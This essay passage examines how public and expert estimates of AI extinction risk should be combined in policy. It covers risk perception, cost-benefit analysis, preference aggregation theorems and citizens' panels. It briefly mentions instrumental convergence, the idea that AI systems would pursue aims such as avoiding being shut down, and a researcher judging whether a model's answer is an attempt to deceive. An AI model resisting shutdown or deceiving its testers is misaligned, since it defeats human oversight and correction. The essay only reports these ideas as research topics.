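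The economist Robert Pollak discussed this subject in his 1998 article *Imagined Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The word "imagined" fits Happyville, where Portney stipulates that the feared risk isn't real. Whether AI poses a real extinction risk is disputed, so calling that risk imagined would assume the answer.

### What fear makes people do

*Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) compares two well-meaning directors. A populist maximises the town's welfare as judged by the residents' pessimistic beliefs, and under some conditions he invests in cleaning the water. A paternalist uses his own beliefs, which seem to favour doing nothing, but he may also invest because he has to take into account how the residents respond to what he does.

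For example, suppose each resident spends $400 a year on bottled water to avoid the tap. A filter would cost $300 per resident, and with it they would go back to tap water. A director who is certain that the water was always safe, but has failed to convince residents, should still install the filter because it ends the spending their false belief causes and saves each of them $100.

People spend money to avoid very small risks in practice, not just in economists' models. Lavaine (2016), in *Pollution de l'eau au Mexique et risques environnementaux*, found that Mexican households spent more on bottled water after an incinerator opened, although the health risk from tap water was close to zero. Income and education had a large influence on this spending.

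The reasoning also applies to AI, with one change. Someone who fears the water can drink something else, but someone who fears extinction from AI can't avoid it by refusing to use a chatbot. She can vote for a ban, though. So an official who is sure AI is harmless might support safety tests he considers pointless, in order to prevent a ban he considers disastrous. The tests would then be a political concession, and if he is wrong about the danger, he may design them badly.

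Portney's town is also unusual because everyone there agrees about the risk. In *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism*, Salanié and Treich (2005) assume that perceptions vary from person to person and that authorities may lack credibility. A populist regulator must then decide whose beliefs to follow.

### What people mean by "risk"

The residents of Happyville are wrong about a fact. But psychologists began to show in the 1970s that lay people and experts can also rate a hazard differently even when they agree on how many people it kills. Hohl (2008) describes the psychologists' approach, the psychometric paradigm, as starting from the idea that risks are objective properties of the environment, which the public's perceptions may not match.

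Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. According to Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while a small group of risk experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. The experts' ratings closely followed the annual deaths from each activity.

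The League members gave nuclear power the lowest number of the 30 activities when asked how many people each would kill in an average year, so the deaths they expected in such a year don't explain why they thought it so risky. They did expect a disastrous year to be far worse. In later studies, people rated hazards on many other qualities, such as how much they dreaded them, whether those exposed had any control, and whether a single accident could kill a great many people. These qualities tended to go together, and Slovic called the cluster "dread risk". The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

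Suppose road accidents kill 1,000 people every year, and a chemical plant has a 1% chance each year of killing 50,000. The plant's expected deaths are only 500 a year. Someone may know this and still call the plant the greater risk, because she thinks losing a whole town is worse than losing the same number of people in scattered accidents, or objects that the plant's neighbours never agreed to the danger. These are value judgements, and a chemical engineer has no special authority to correct them.

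Extinction by AI has almost every quality in the dread cluster to an extreme degree, so we should expect people to rate it as a serious risk even if they think it improbable. A respondent who told *Politico*'s pollsters that AI poses "a significant risk" may have put the probability at one in a thousand but strongly objected to companies imposing that risk on her. Her answer is a reasonable judgement of how much the danger matters but a poor estimate of its probability, because someone who put the chance at 20% could have given the same answer.

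Treating such answers as probabilities can also count the badness of extinction twice. Suppose a respondent thinks the risk is 1% but says 10% because the outcome is so terrible. An analyst who multiplies that 10% by a very large figure for the badness of extinction has included the badness in both numbers. An analyst who wants to respect her values should try to get the 1% from her, and then ask separately how bad she thinks extinction would be.

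The psychometric defence of lay ratings has limits. The strongest correlations are between average scores for different hazards, and the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that these qualities explain much less of the differences between individuals. It is also doubtful whether some of them reflect values. Novelty makes people uneasy about a technology, and it may be a reason to distrust confident estimates, but the unease can also wear off. Still, in 1989 work with A. Myrick Freeman, Portney himself had urged economists to recognise that the public cares about more than the statistical size of a risk.

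### Values or blunders

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". He thinks exaggerated fears are mostly blunders, and recommends that politically insulated experts regulate risks using cost-benefit analysis. The experts would take the probabilities from science and infer the value of avoiding a risk from people's choices. For instance, if workers demand an extra $100 for a job that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, analysts infer that avoiding one death is worth $10 million.

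Sunstein's best evidence concerns what he calls probability neglect (Sunstein 2002). *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, which he wrote with the economist Richard Zeckhauser, discusses an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. They offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of it and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they offered $1 and $18. The probability rose 99-fold in both cases, but people hardly responded to the increase when the threat was a shock. If people react to extinction as they did to the shock, voters might demand a pause about as strongly at a probability of one in a million as at 1%. Regulators can't ignore probability in this way. In 1980, for example, a plurality of the US Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show that a risk was "significant", which depends on its probability, before regulating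 it.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book, that he had left out *cultural cognition*, people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their cultural worldviews. Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* compares three theories of how people judge risk. In the first, people weigh costs and benefits sensibly, and emotion is only a by-product. In Sunstein's, people use emotion as a shortcut, which leads to systematic errors. In Kahan's own, people often ask, consciously or not, what it would mean for the law to call an activity dangerous, and emotion helps them see whether that would affirm or insult their values. Kahan cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for whom fear is an accurate response when something threatens the well-being a person values. He also cites the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio,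 whose work shows that people with damage to a brain area involved in emotion are worse at recognising what might affect the things they care about.

The strongest evidence for Kahan's view is that Americans divide over climate change and gun control along political lines. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* points out that nothing in a theory of mental shortcuts suggests that people with one set of values rely on them more than people with another. Kahan and three colleagues also tested whether better reasoning removes the errors. They gave people a small table of results from an invented study of a skin cream and asked whether the cream had worked. Fewer than half answered correctly, and people who were good with numbers did better. They then presented the table as a study of gun control and crime. This time, numerical skill helped a great deal when the correct answer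 suited people's politics, and very little when it didn't. If mistaken beliefs came only from poor reasoning, the best reasoners should have made fewer mistakes whichever answer was correct.

In his reply, *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) argues that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's information and ability to process it. One way this happens is through social influence. Someone without time to study gun control may reasonably rely on the people around her, who mostly share her politics. His account explains a good deal, but it fits the gun-control experiment less well, because participants had the data in front of them and those best able to read it still let their politics distort their reading.

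Sunstein seems to have the stronger argument about how governments should treat mistaken beliefs, even if Kahan is right about where those beliefs come from. A person who dislikes big business may express that dislike by overestimating how many cancers a factory causes, but she is still wrong about the cancers. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, maintain that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such perceptions. They also concede that they overstated their position if they seemed to say that democracy must respect every such perception, however factually misguided.

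A fair test of a policy preference is whether someone would keep it if she came to believe the facts. If she wants to close a harmless factory only because she thinks it causes cancer, her preference depends on an error. If she would still want it closed after learning that it is harmless, a legislator should ask what her other reason is and whether it justifies closing the factory. Kahan expects many people to keep their preferences, but Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues found in 2007 that reducing people's bias brought the policy preferences of opposing sides closer together.

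For now, Sunstein's diagnosis better fits public opinion on AI extinction. Trump and Harris voters are about equally alarmed, and people's estimates fall 600,000-fold when the question changes, which suggests that they struggle to judge small probabilities. But his remedy, cost-benefit analysis, would not necessarily lead to calmer policy, because it might recommend very expensive precautions. Even the estimate of the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration implies 9.6 million expected deaths. At $10 million each, removing the risk would be worth $96 trillion, most of a year's world output. This calculation is shaky, because the price a worker puts on a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is a poor guide to the value of the human species.

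### Happyville in both directions

To match Happyville more closely, suppose that every AI expert put the chance of extinction at one in a billion while the public put it at 15%. The experts' figure implies 8 expected deaths, which at $10 million each would justify spending $80 million on removing the risk, far less than a long pause would cost. The government should follow the experts on the probability, and perhaps pay for some cheap safety testing to reassure people. But the public might have a better reason to disbelieve the experts than Portney's residents did, because his assessors included people who worked for the campaigners. If most of the unworried AI experts worked for AI companies, distrusting them would be reasonable, and their agreement would be weaker evidence.

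If every expert put the risk at 10% and the public would pay nothing to reduce it, the situation would be like Happyville with real poison in the water. If benefits are whatever people will pay for, precautions are worthless and the director should let the town drink, which hardly anyone would accept. Counting fear as a harm gives no reason to act either, since the public isn't afraid and a warning would frighten people. Johansson-Stenman's approach gives a better answer, because the objective risk affects people's welfare whether or not they notice it. Sunstein's concept of misfearing also covers the case, since he thinks that people sometimes neglect serious risks as well as fearing trivial ones. A government that acted without public support might still lose the next election and see its policy reversed, so it would also need to persuade people.

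Readers can test their own view against both cases. A campaigner who argues that a pause must be right because the public fears extinction should ask whether she would have dropped the idea in 2016, when few Britons thought AI was likely to cause it. Someone who dismisses public alarm today as ignorance should give public calm no more weight. In both invented cases, the probability should come from the experts, but largely because they all agree.

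### When the experts disagree

Neither invented case matches AI, although some comparisons make the first seem close to it. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible effects of AI in areas such as health care, jobs and warfare. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each effect was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The experts thought the effects more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Risk also had about half the weight of benefit in the public's overall ratings, and about a third in the experts'. So even if the two groups had agreed on every risk and benefit, the public would have been less favourable to AI. These weights are statistical estimates from the ratings, not priorities that participants stated, but they suggest that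 part of the gap between the groups is a difference in values.

Experts and the public can have different outlooks on AI but similar concerns about regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey from April 2025, 56% of AI experts and 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the adults were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

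The public also seems to know more about some risks than one might expect. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey of 960 Americans about scenarios in which AI tools fail. Eight specialists in responsible AI had first evaluated the scenarios to establish what was going wrong in each. Earlier work had suggested that many people are aware of only a few kinds of risk, but these participants raised a wide range. People can learn about such risks from using the tools, which isn't true of extinction.

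Such comparisons treat experts as one group, but experts disagree a great deal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, a method in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see one another's answers in between. Each chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the period from 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. The experts' concerns also did not always match their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th in severity. The study suggests that this may be partly because experts too chose risks that came readily to mind when those risks lay outside their own field.

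Experts are more deeply divided on extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, including safety researchers, academics and people in industry. They fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being shut down. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but it may also be that people who find the subject implausible don't read about it.

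This disagreement weakens Sunstein's argument for insulated experts, which depends on having an expert estimate to replace the public's. A belief counts as a blunder when it conflicts with what science has established. But an estimate of 15% lies between those of the sceptical and worried groups in the adversarial collaboration, so an official can't call it a blunder just by pointing to the experts. It may still be a blunder, since an estimate can fall within a very wide range by luck.

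An official who wants to defer to experts also has to choose which ones, and that choice may depend on the official's values. Kahan and colleagues claim that their theory explains disagreement among experts better than Sunstein's does. If so, choosing between more worried and less worried experts could mean choosing a worldview. Nobody has shown that differences in worldview divide AI experts. They could equally disagree because they have read different things or because the evidence supports both views.

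If five of Portney's assessors had said the contaminant was harmless and five had said it was deadly, the director would have to decide how to weigh paying for a useless filter against letting people drink poison. The residents are entitled to a large say in that decision because their money and lives are at stake. They still wouldn't know better than the assessors whether the water was safe. Expert disagreement therefore gives citizens a bigger role in deciding how cautious to be, but it doesn't make their estimates of the probability more accurate.

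An official can have reason for caution even if she thinks the more worried experts are probably wrong. Suppose she adopts a limit of 1%, a risk that half of Noetel's Australian respondents would refuse, and believes that either the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% or the worried group's estimate of 20% is right. If she gives the worried group a 4.4% chance of being right, the overall risk is about 1% (0.044 × 20% + 0.956 × 0.12%), and any higher chance puts it over her limit. This calculation uses no lay estimate of the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute picked these groups because they were far apart, so they don't represent expert opinion as a whole, and a different pair would give a different figure.

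## Whether one average confuses two roles, and how to keep them apart

The official who adopted a limit of 1% took the limit from public opinion and the probabilities from specialists. Someone who averages the public's probabilities with the experts' puts public opinion into the estimate, and critics can say she confuses evidence with votes. An opinion used as evidence should count for more when it comes from a better forecaster, while an opinion used as a vote should count the same as anyone else's, however badly the voter forecasts. In an average each person has a single weight, which can't both depend on reliability and ignore it. So an analyst can't learn from the average what the evidence supports, and a legislator can't learn from it what citizens want.

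### How good the argument is

An estimate's influence should depend mainly on its reliability, and to a lesser extent on its independence. Considering independence doesn't help defend the average, because independence is also a matter of evidence, and having the right to vote doesn't make someone a better source about AI.

Some philosophers dispute that everyone is owed an equal say. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. For extinction this makes little difference, since everyone would die, although a child would lose more years than a pensioner.

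Juries are a harder case for the critic because they show that people can have equal votes on a question of fact, such as whether the defendant fired the gun. But courts don't average the jurors' probabilities with the ballistics expert's. The jurors hear her testimony, decide whether to believe it, and then determine the verdict with their equal votes.

The premise that one weight can't express both roles is too strong as it stands, because equal weights would suit both the analyst and the legislator if lay people and experts were equally reliable and made independent errors. Even when the two roles call for different weights, an official could compromise. Suppose she thinks the public's knowledge justifies 5% of the weight and fairness requires a third, and she settles on 20%. With the invented estimates of 5% for experts and 15% for the public, the evidence as she sees it supports 5.5%,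 and her compromise gives 7%. She then has to plan for a 7% risk when she believes it is 5.5%, or announce 7% and plan for 5.5%.

The compromise may not even help the public get what it wants. Suppose the public puts the risk at only 1% but still wants a pause in AI development because it won't accept a 1% chance of extinction. Giving the public's estimate 20% of the weight lowers the official's estimate from about 5% to 4.2%, which weakens the case for the pause the public wants. This seems to me the most serious fault in a mixed average, and it doesn't depend on lay people forecasting badly.

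### What one changed answer does to the average

Figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the public survey that accompanied it can illustrate the charge that one average confuses two roles. The median estimates of the chance of extinction by AI were 2% for the 912 college graduates, 0.38% for the 89 superforecasters and 3% for the 80 experts. A simple example assumes that everyone in a group held the group's median, then replaces only the graduates' 2% with the 1 in 30 million from the odds version of the question.

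| Rule | Lay answer of 2% | Lay answer of 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weight per group | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Geometric pool, equal weight per group | 1.3% | 0.016% |
| Linear pool, equal weight per head | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| Geometric pool, equal weight per head | 1.8% | about 1 in 4 million |

The change between the two columns does not reflect any new information about AI. With equal weight per group, the linear pool falls by little more than a third, because one group in three can't pull the average below what the other two contribute. It would still be 1.1% if the graduates had said 1 in 30,000, a thousand times their actual answer. The geometric pool multiplies the answers, so a tiny number lowers it much more, in this case by a factor of more than 80. Choosing between the rules means deciding whether very low answers should have little effect on the average or dominate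 it.

Weighting each respondent equally makes things worse, because the graduates then have 84% of the weight. If a government tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000, the geometric pool weighted this way goes from 180 times that limit to about 1/400 of it. The government would abandon its emergency measures because a researcher had changed the answer box and added examples.

Even if the experts' and superforecasters' medians also fell in odds, a reader would need all three medians, not just their average, to see which had moved.

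It is hard to find clear published examples of an average that mixes a poll of the public with a survey of experts. The organisation that collected these medians reported them separately. The closest example in regular use is probably the community forecast on Metaculus, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Anyone can register and predict, so a machine learning researcher and a retired teacher can both contribute to one figure for an AI question. But the users have chosen to forecast, and the site presents the result as a prediction without claiming that it represents citizens. Conflation is therefore less of a problem in published statistics than in how people are tempted to use them, such as by describing the risk as "between 2% and 5%, according to experts and the public".

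### Adding up values and beliefs separately

Economists who study collective choice face much the same problem. They often begin with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. When outcomes are uncertain, a person's preference depends on what she expects to happen and how much she would like it. Applying the principle *ex ante*, before anyone knows what will happen, means respecting people's beliefs as well as their values. Applying it *ex post*, to final outcomes, means respecting only their values, so whoever decides for the group needs to get the probabilities from somewhere else.

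Hammond (1981), in *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty*, examined the conflict between these approaches and came to prefer the second. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe the classic objection that the first extends people's sovereignty from values to facts. An observer has to take people's values as given, but she can dispute their probabilities with evidence. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, draw the same distinction about trade. Trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes can't be wrong, but if two people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one may be mistaken.

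People can unanimously support a proposal because their disagreements about its effects and about what is desirable cancel out. Mongin (2015) calls this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to let an international organisation build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens are eager to leave their old way of life behind and expect the bridge to sweep it away. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this unanimity gives the organisation no reason to build it, because the citizens' reasons contradict each other.

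This example adapts one from Mongin and Pivato to AI. Ava thinks a new AI system has a 60% chance of replacing most jobs, which she scores at 20, and a 40% chance of leaving work as it is, which she scores at −10. Ben thinks the system has a 60% chance of leaving work as it is, which he scores at 20, and a 40% chance of replacing most jobs, which he scores at −10. Both score not building the system at 0. Each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 from building it, so both are in favour. A poll that asked only whether they supported the system would record agreement, even though they disagree about what it will do and which outcome would be good.

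The example illustrates a theorem that Mongin proved in 1995. Suppose that Ava, Ben and society all choose by expected value, and that society always follows Ava and Ben when they agree. With two possible futures, Ava's and Ben's expected values are each the sum of two products of a probability and a score. Society has to combine these four products into two, one for each future. It can do this for every plan only if Ava and Ben have the same probabilities or the same values, provided they rank at least one pair of plans the same way. If they have the same values, society's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs, which is the guarantee for linear pools described earlier. That guarantee rarely covers a whole country, because people want different things.

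Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, avoid the problem by weakening the Pareto principle. To show why this is needed, they describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each scores winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and being killed at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both prefer to fight, because each expects a score of at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. But whoever wins, their scores add up to −4, compared with 0 if they don't fight, so the duel is worse on their combined values whatever one believes about the outcome. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that society should not cite the gentlemen's agreement as a reason for the duel, though they don't claim that the duel should not take place.

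Their weaker principle requires society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes of the options. They proved that society satisfies it exactly when its values are a weighted combination of people's values and its probabilities are, separately, a weighted combination of people's probabilities. The two sets of weights need not match, so a government could weight everyone's values equally and still give nearly all the weight on probabilities to the best forecasters. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* similarly shows that its "belief-proof" Pareto condition, which restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, is equivalent to combining beliefs and tastes separately.

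This supports keeping the two roles apart, but the theorem still requires society to average probabilities, which can go badly wrong. Mongin gives an example with an urn (the numbers are added here). Suppose 1% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball privately and put it back, then estimate the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person almost certainly drew a black one, so she answers 1%. If both answer 1%, the linear and geometric pools are also 1%, and the multiplicative pool is about 1 in 485,000. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both people drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. The observer needs to know where the estimates came from to combine them properly, and pollsters rarely ask.

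Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to settling values and beliefs with a single theorem because they regard the choice of collective beliefs as an epistemic problem and the choice of how to weigh people's welfare as an ethical one. Their solution to the ethical problem uses only events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. For instance, two people may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but both will give about a 10% chance that its sixth decimal digit is a 7. If society has to follow people's unanimous preferences only on bets that approach this kind of agreement, it must combine their values in a weighted sum, but it can get its probabilities in some other way.

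Keeping the two roles apart has limits. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one, as a cautious official might for AI extinction risk. One of its theorems shows that a variant of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes even if they all share the same range.

Extinction also makes it harder to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Economists usually infer a person's probabilities from her choices by assuming that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. Mongin and Pivato note that this assumption looks doubtful when one possible state is the near destruction of life on Earth. A bet that pays $1,000 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone who is certain of extinction, since she won't be there to collect. So nobody can tell from her refusal to bet,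 or from her support for a pause, whether she thinks extinction is likely or merely thinks it is terrible.

Voters' conflicting reasons do not make a vote illegitimate. Mongin separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. If some legislators vote for a pause because they fear extinction and others because they fear for jobs, the law is still valid. An opinion poll records preferences without deciding anything, so the reasons behind those preferences matter more.

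### Replies on behalf of a mixed figure

Giving the public a small weight does little to a linear pool but can change a geometric pool a lot. Suppose the public gets 10% of the weight, and the tournament's experts and superforecasters split the rest equally. The linear pool is 1.72%, compared with 1.69% without the public, and it drops to 1.52% if the graduates answer in odds. The same switch to odds lowers the geometric pool from 1.14% to 0.30%. With the linear pool and no switch to odds, the public moves the estimate by only 0.03 percentage points. If that influence is too small to do harm, it is also too small to give the public a meaningful say, and a citizen who learned of it could reasonably feel humoured.

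Another reply is that experts' probabilities contain value judgements too, so the public's values would only add to those already there. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as scientists. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of an ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

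Suppose ignoring a real danger would be 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. Then it makes sense to act whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, because at 1% acting and not acting have the same expected harm (0.99 × 1 = 0.01 × 99). If ignoring the danger would be only 9 times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the claim that the evidence supports that number. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier stages of research. Her main case was dioxin, a toxic chemical that scientists tested on rats. Pathologists had to judge whether changes in the rats' livers were tumours, and different evaluations of the same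 slides produced different counts. A pathologist who worries more about missing a carcinogen than raising a false alarm has a reason to classify a borderline slide as showing a tumour.

Something similar probably happens with AI. A researcher who tests a model has to decide whether an odd answer counts as an attempt to deceive her. A forecaster who can't choose between 1% and 10% may say 10% because she worries more about complacency, while a colleague who worries more about needless regulation says 1%. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore can't be perfectly clean, which is a problem for anyone who wants experts to supply the facts and citizens the values.

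But if experts have rounded up out of caution, averaging in the public's figure leaves their rounding in place and adds another set of unlabelled judgements, some rounded up and some rounded down. It would be better to ask the forecasters how they handled borderline cases, and to ask citizens how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas recommended involving the public in such judgements while scientists are still assessing a risk. Her argument gives citizens a bigger role than the defender of averaging does, but at a different point in the process.

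The defender can also say that leaving the public out hides whose judgement counts. An experts-only figure looks neutral, but somebody chose the experts, and choosing the tournament's superforecasters over its domain experts makes the figure about eight times lower. This is a good reason to publish how the experts were chosen, and perhaps to let outsiders help choose them. It doesn't justify mixing in the public, which hides more, because readers can't tell from "1.9%" that the college graduates supply 87% of it.

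Officials need a single probability when they have to calculate something, such as how much to spend on safety research. They can get one by combining estimates and weighting each, including the public's, only by its reliability. They don't need to use the same number as evidence that they have consulted voters.

### Separate columns

The simplest alternative is to publish each group's answers side by side, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for its panel on AI. Readers can then see differences that an average would hide and ask what explains them. For example, the median expert on the panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%.

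However, columns with the same heading look like rival answers to the same question, and readers may average them or conclude that the public needs correcting. A column for the public's estimate of extinction risk would also need a note on how the pollster asked, since the figure could be either 2% or 1 in 30 million depending on the method. And a single median per column hides disagreement within each group. On whether AI will substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040, the most optimistic quarter of the institute's experts gave a probability of at least 81% and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. That range is much wider than most of the gaps between experts and the public. Showing the spread of answers in each column would help, but it would make the table more complicated.

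Columns also leave the reader to work out what to do with the public's estimate. If the aim is to give citizens a say, it would be more useful for their column to show answers to a question on which they have some authority.

### A probability from experts, a limit from the public

In a two-stage design, experts estimate the probability of a harm and the public sets the acceptable-risk threshold. If citizens would tolerate a risk of extinction of at most 1 in 10,000, the tournament experts' estimate of 3% is 300 times that limit, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times the limit. The risk is unacceptable on either estimate, so a legislator can act without deciding which is right. The public's own probability estimates don't enter the calculation, so a lay respondent who thinks the risk is zero has the same influence on the limit as one who thinks it is 50%.

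Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, already works in a similar way, although officials set the limits. In 2001 it suggested 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an activity should impose on a member of the public in the wider interest of society. That annual risk adds up to about 0.7% from 2026 to 2100, so by this limit the experts' 3% is only about four times too high and the superforecasters' estimate is acceptable. The limit and the estimate have to cover the same period, and a pollster who leaves the period out of the question can change the result by a factor of about 75. The British limit also concerns one person's death. Extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths because it also ends everything that people might have done later, so citizens might want a much stricter limit.

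The weakest point of the design is that the limit is itself a small probability, which lay people have trouble with. If their estimates in percentages and in odds differ by a factor of half a million, their limits may be just as unstable. The experts' 3% is three times too high if the limit is 1%, a risk that half of the Australians surveyed would refuse, and 900,000 times too high if the limit is the 1 in 30 million that applies to a flight. The mistakes are at least about what people want, so a pollster can reduce them by explaining the question better and asking again, without knowing the true risk of extinction.

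A limit also leaves out the benefits, which affect how much risk people will tolerate. Surveys could instead ask people to choose between packages, such as advanced AI in ten years with a 3% risk or in thirty years with a 0.5% risk, and describe the medical and economic losses from the delay. The answers would show how people trade risk against time, and analysts could apply them to whatever probabilities experts estimate. But the packages would have to describe the benefits of AI, and experts don't agree about those either.

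### Citizens who have heard the arguments

A survey respondent has a minute or so to decide how much extinction risk she would accept. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Citizens' juries and panels are smaller and usually end with recommendations.

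Several groups have tried these methods on AI. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After deliberating, most participants thought that, as long as people were informed, it was acceptable for a chatbot to use their past conversations to give better answers and to behave like a human. In Britain that autumn, a People's Panel of eleven members of the public followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit. Its recommendations included a global body to govern AI, made up of citizens as well as experts and governments.

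Two English citizens' juries in 2019 come closest to the two-stage design. Each had 18 members, who considered AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors preferred accuracy to explanations. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. The organisers gave the jurors the technical facts, including how accurate each system was, and the jurors decided what mattered more. Their answers varied sensibly with what was at stake.

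In another experiment from 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Engineers then trained a model on the rules that won broad support. It did about as well as a model trained on the company's own rules on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. The public set the aims, and the engineers worked out how to meet them. However, the participants voted online without the briefings and discussion of a deliberative poll.

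None of these exercises settled how much risk of extinction people would accept, and it isn't obvious that the methods would work as well for that question. Jurors can imagine being a stroke patient, but they have no experience to help them judge a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, and a good speaker might move them a long way, as Soares seems to have moved the newcomers at Harvard. With 18 people in a room, one persuasive witness could set the limit for a whole country. Running several panels with different witnesses would show how much the limit depends on the witness. If the panels set limits a thousand times apart, a government would at least know there was no settled public judgement to follow.

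Organisers have a lot of influence too. Meta had a commercial interest in what people would accept from chatbots, and a forum run by a campaign against AI would have the opposite interest. A parliament could commission a panel and let companies and campaigners each choose some of the witnesses. Even so, after spending days on the subject, participants would no longer be typical of the public. Defenders of deliberative polls see this as the point, since the result shows what the public would think if better informed. But a voter who wasn't there may not see why a better-informed stranger should speak for her.

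It would also be a mistake to average the panel's own estimates of the probability of extinction with the experts'. After several days of listening to experts, the members would mostly repeat what they had heard, so the experts would count twice. The organisers could instead ask the panel to set a limit on acceptable risk, before telling it the experts' estimates. Otherwise a member who already wants a pause, and who has heard the superforecasters' 0.38%, can choose a limit of 0.3% to justify one.
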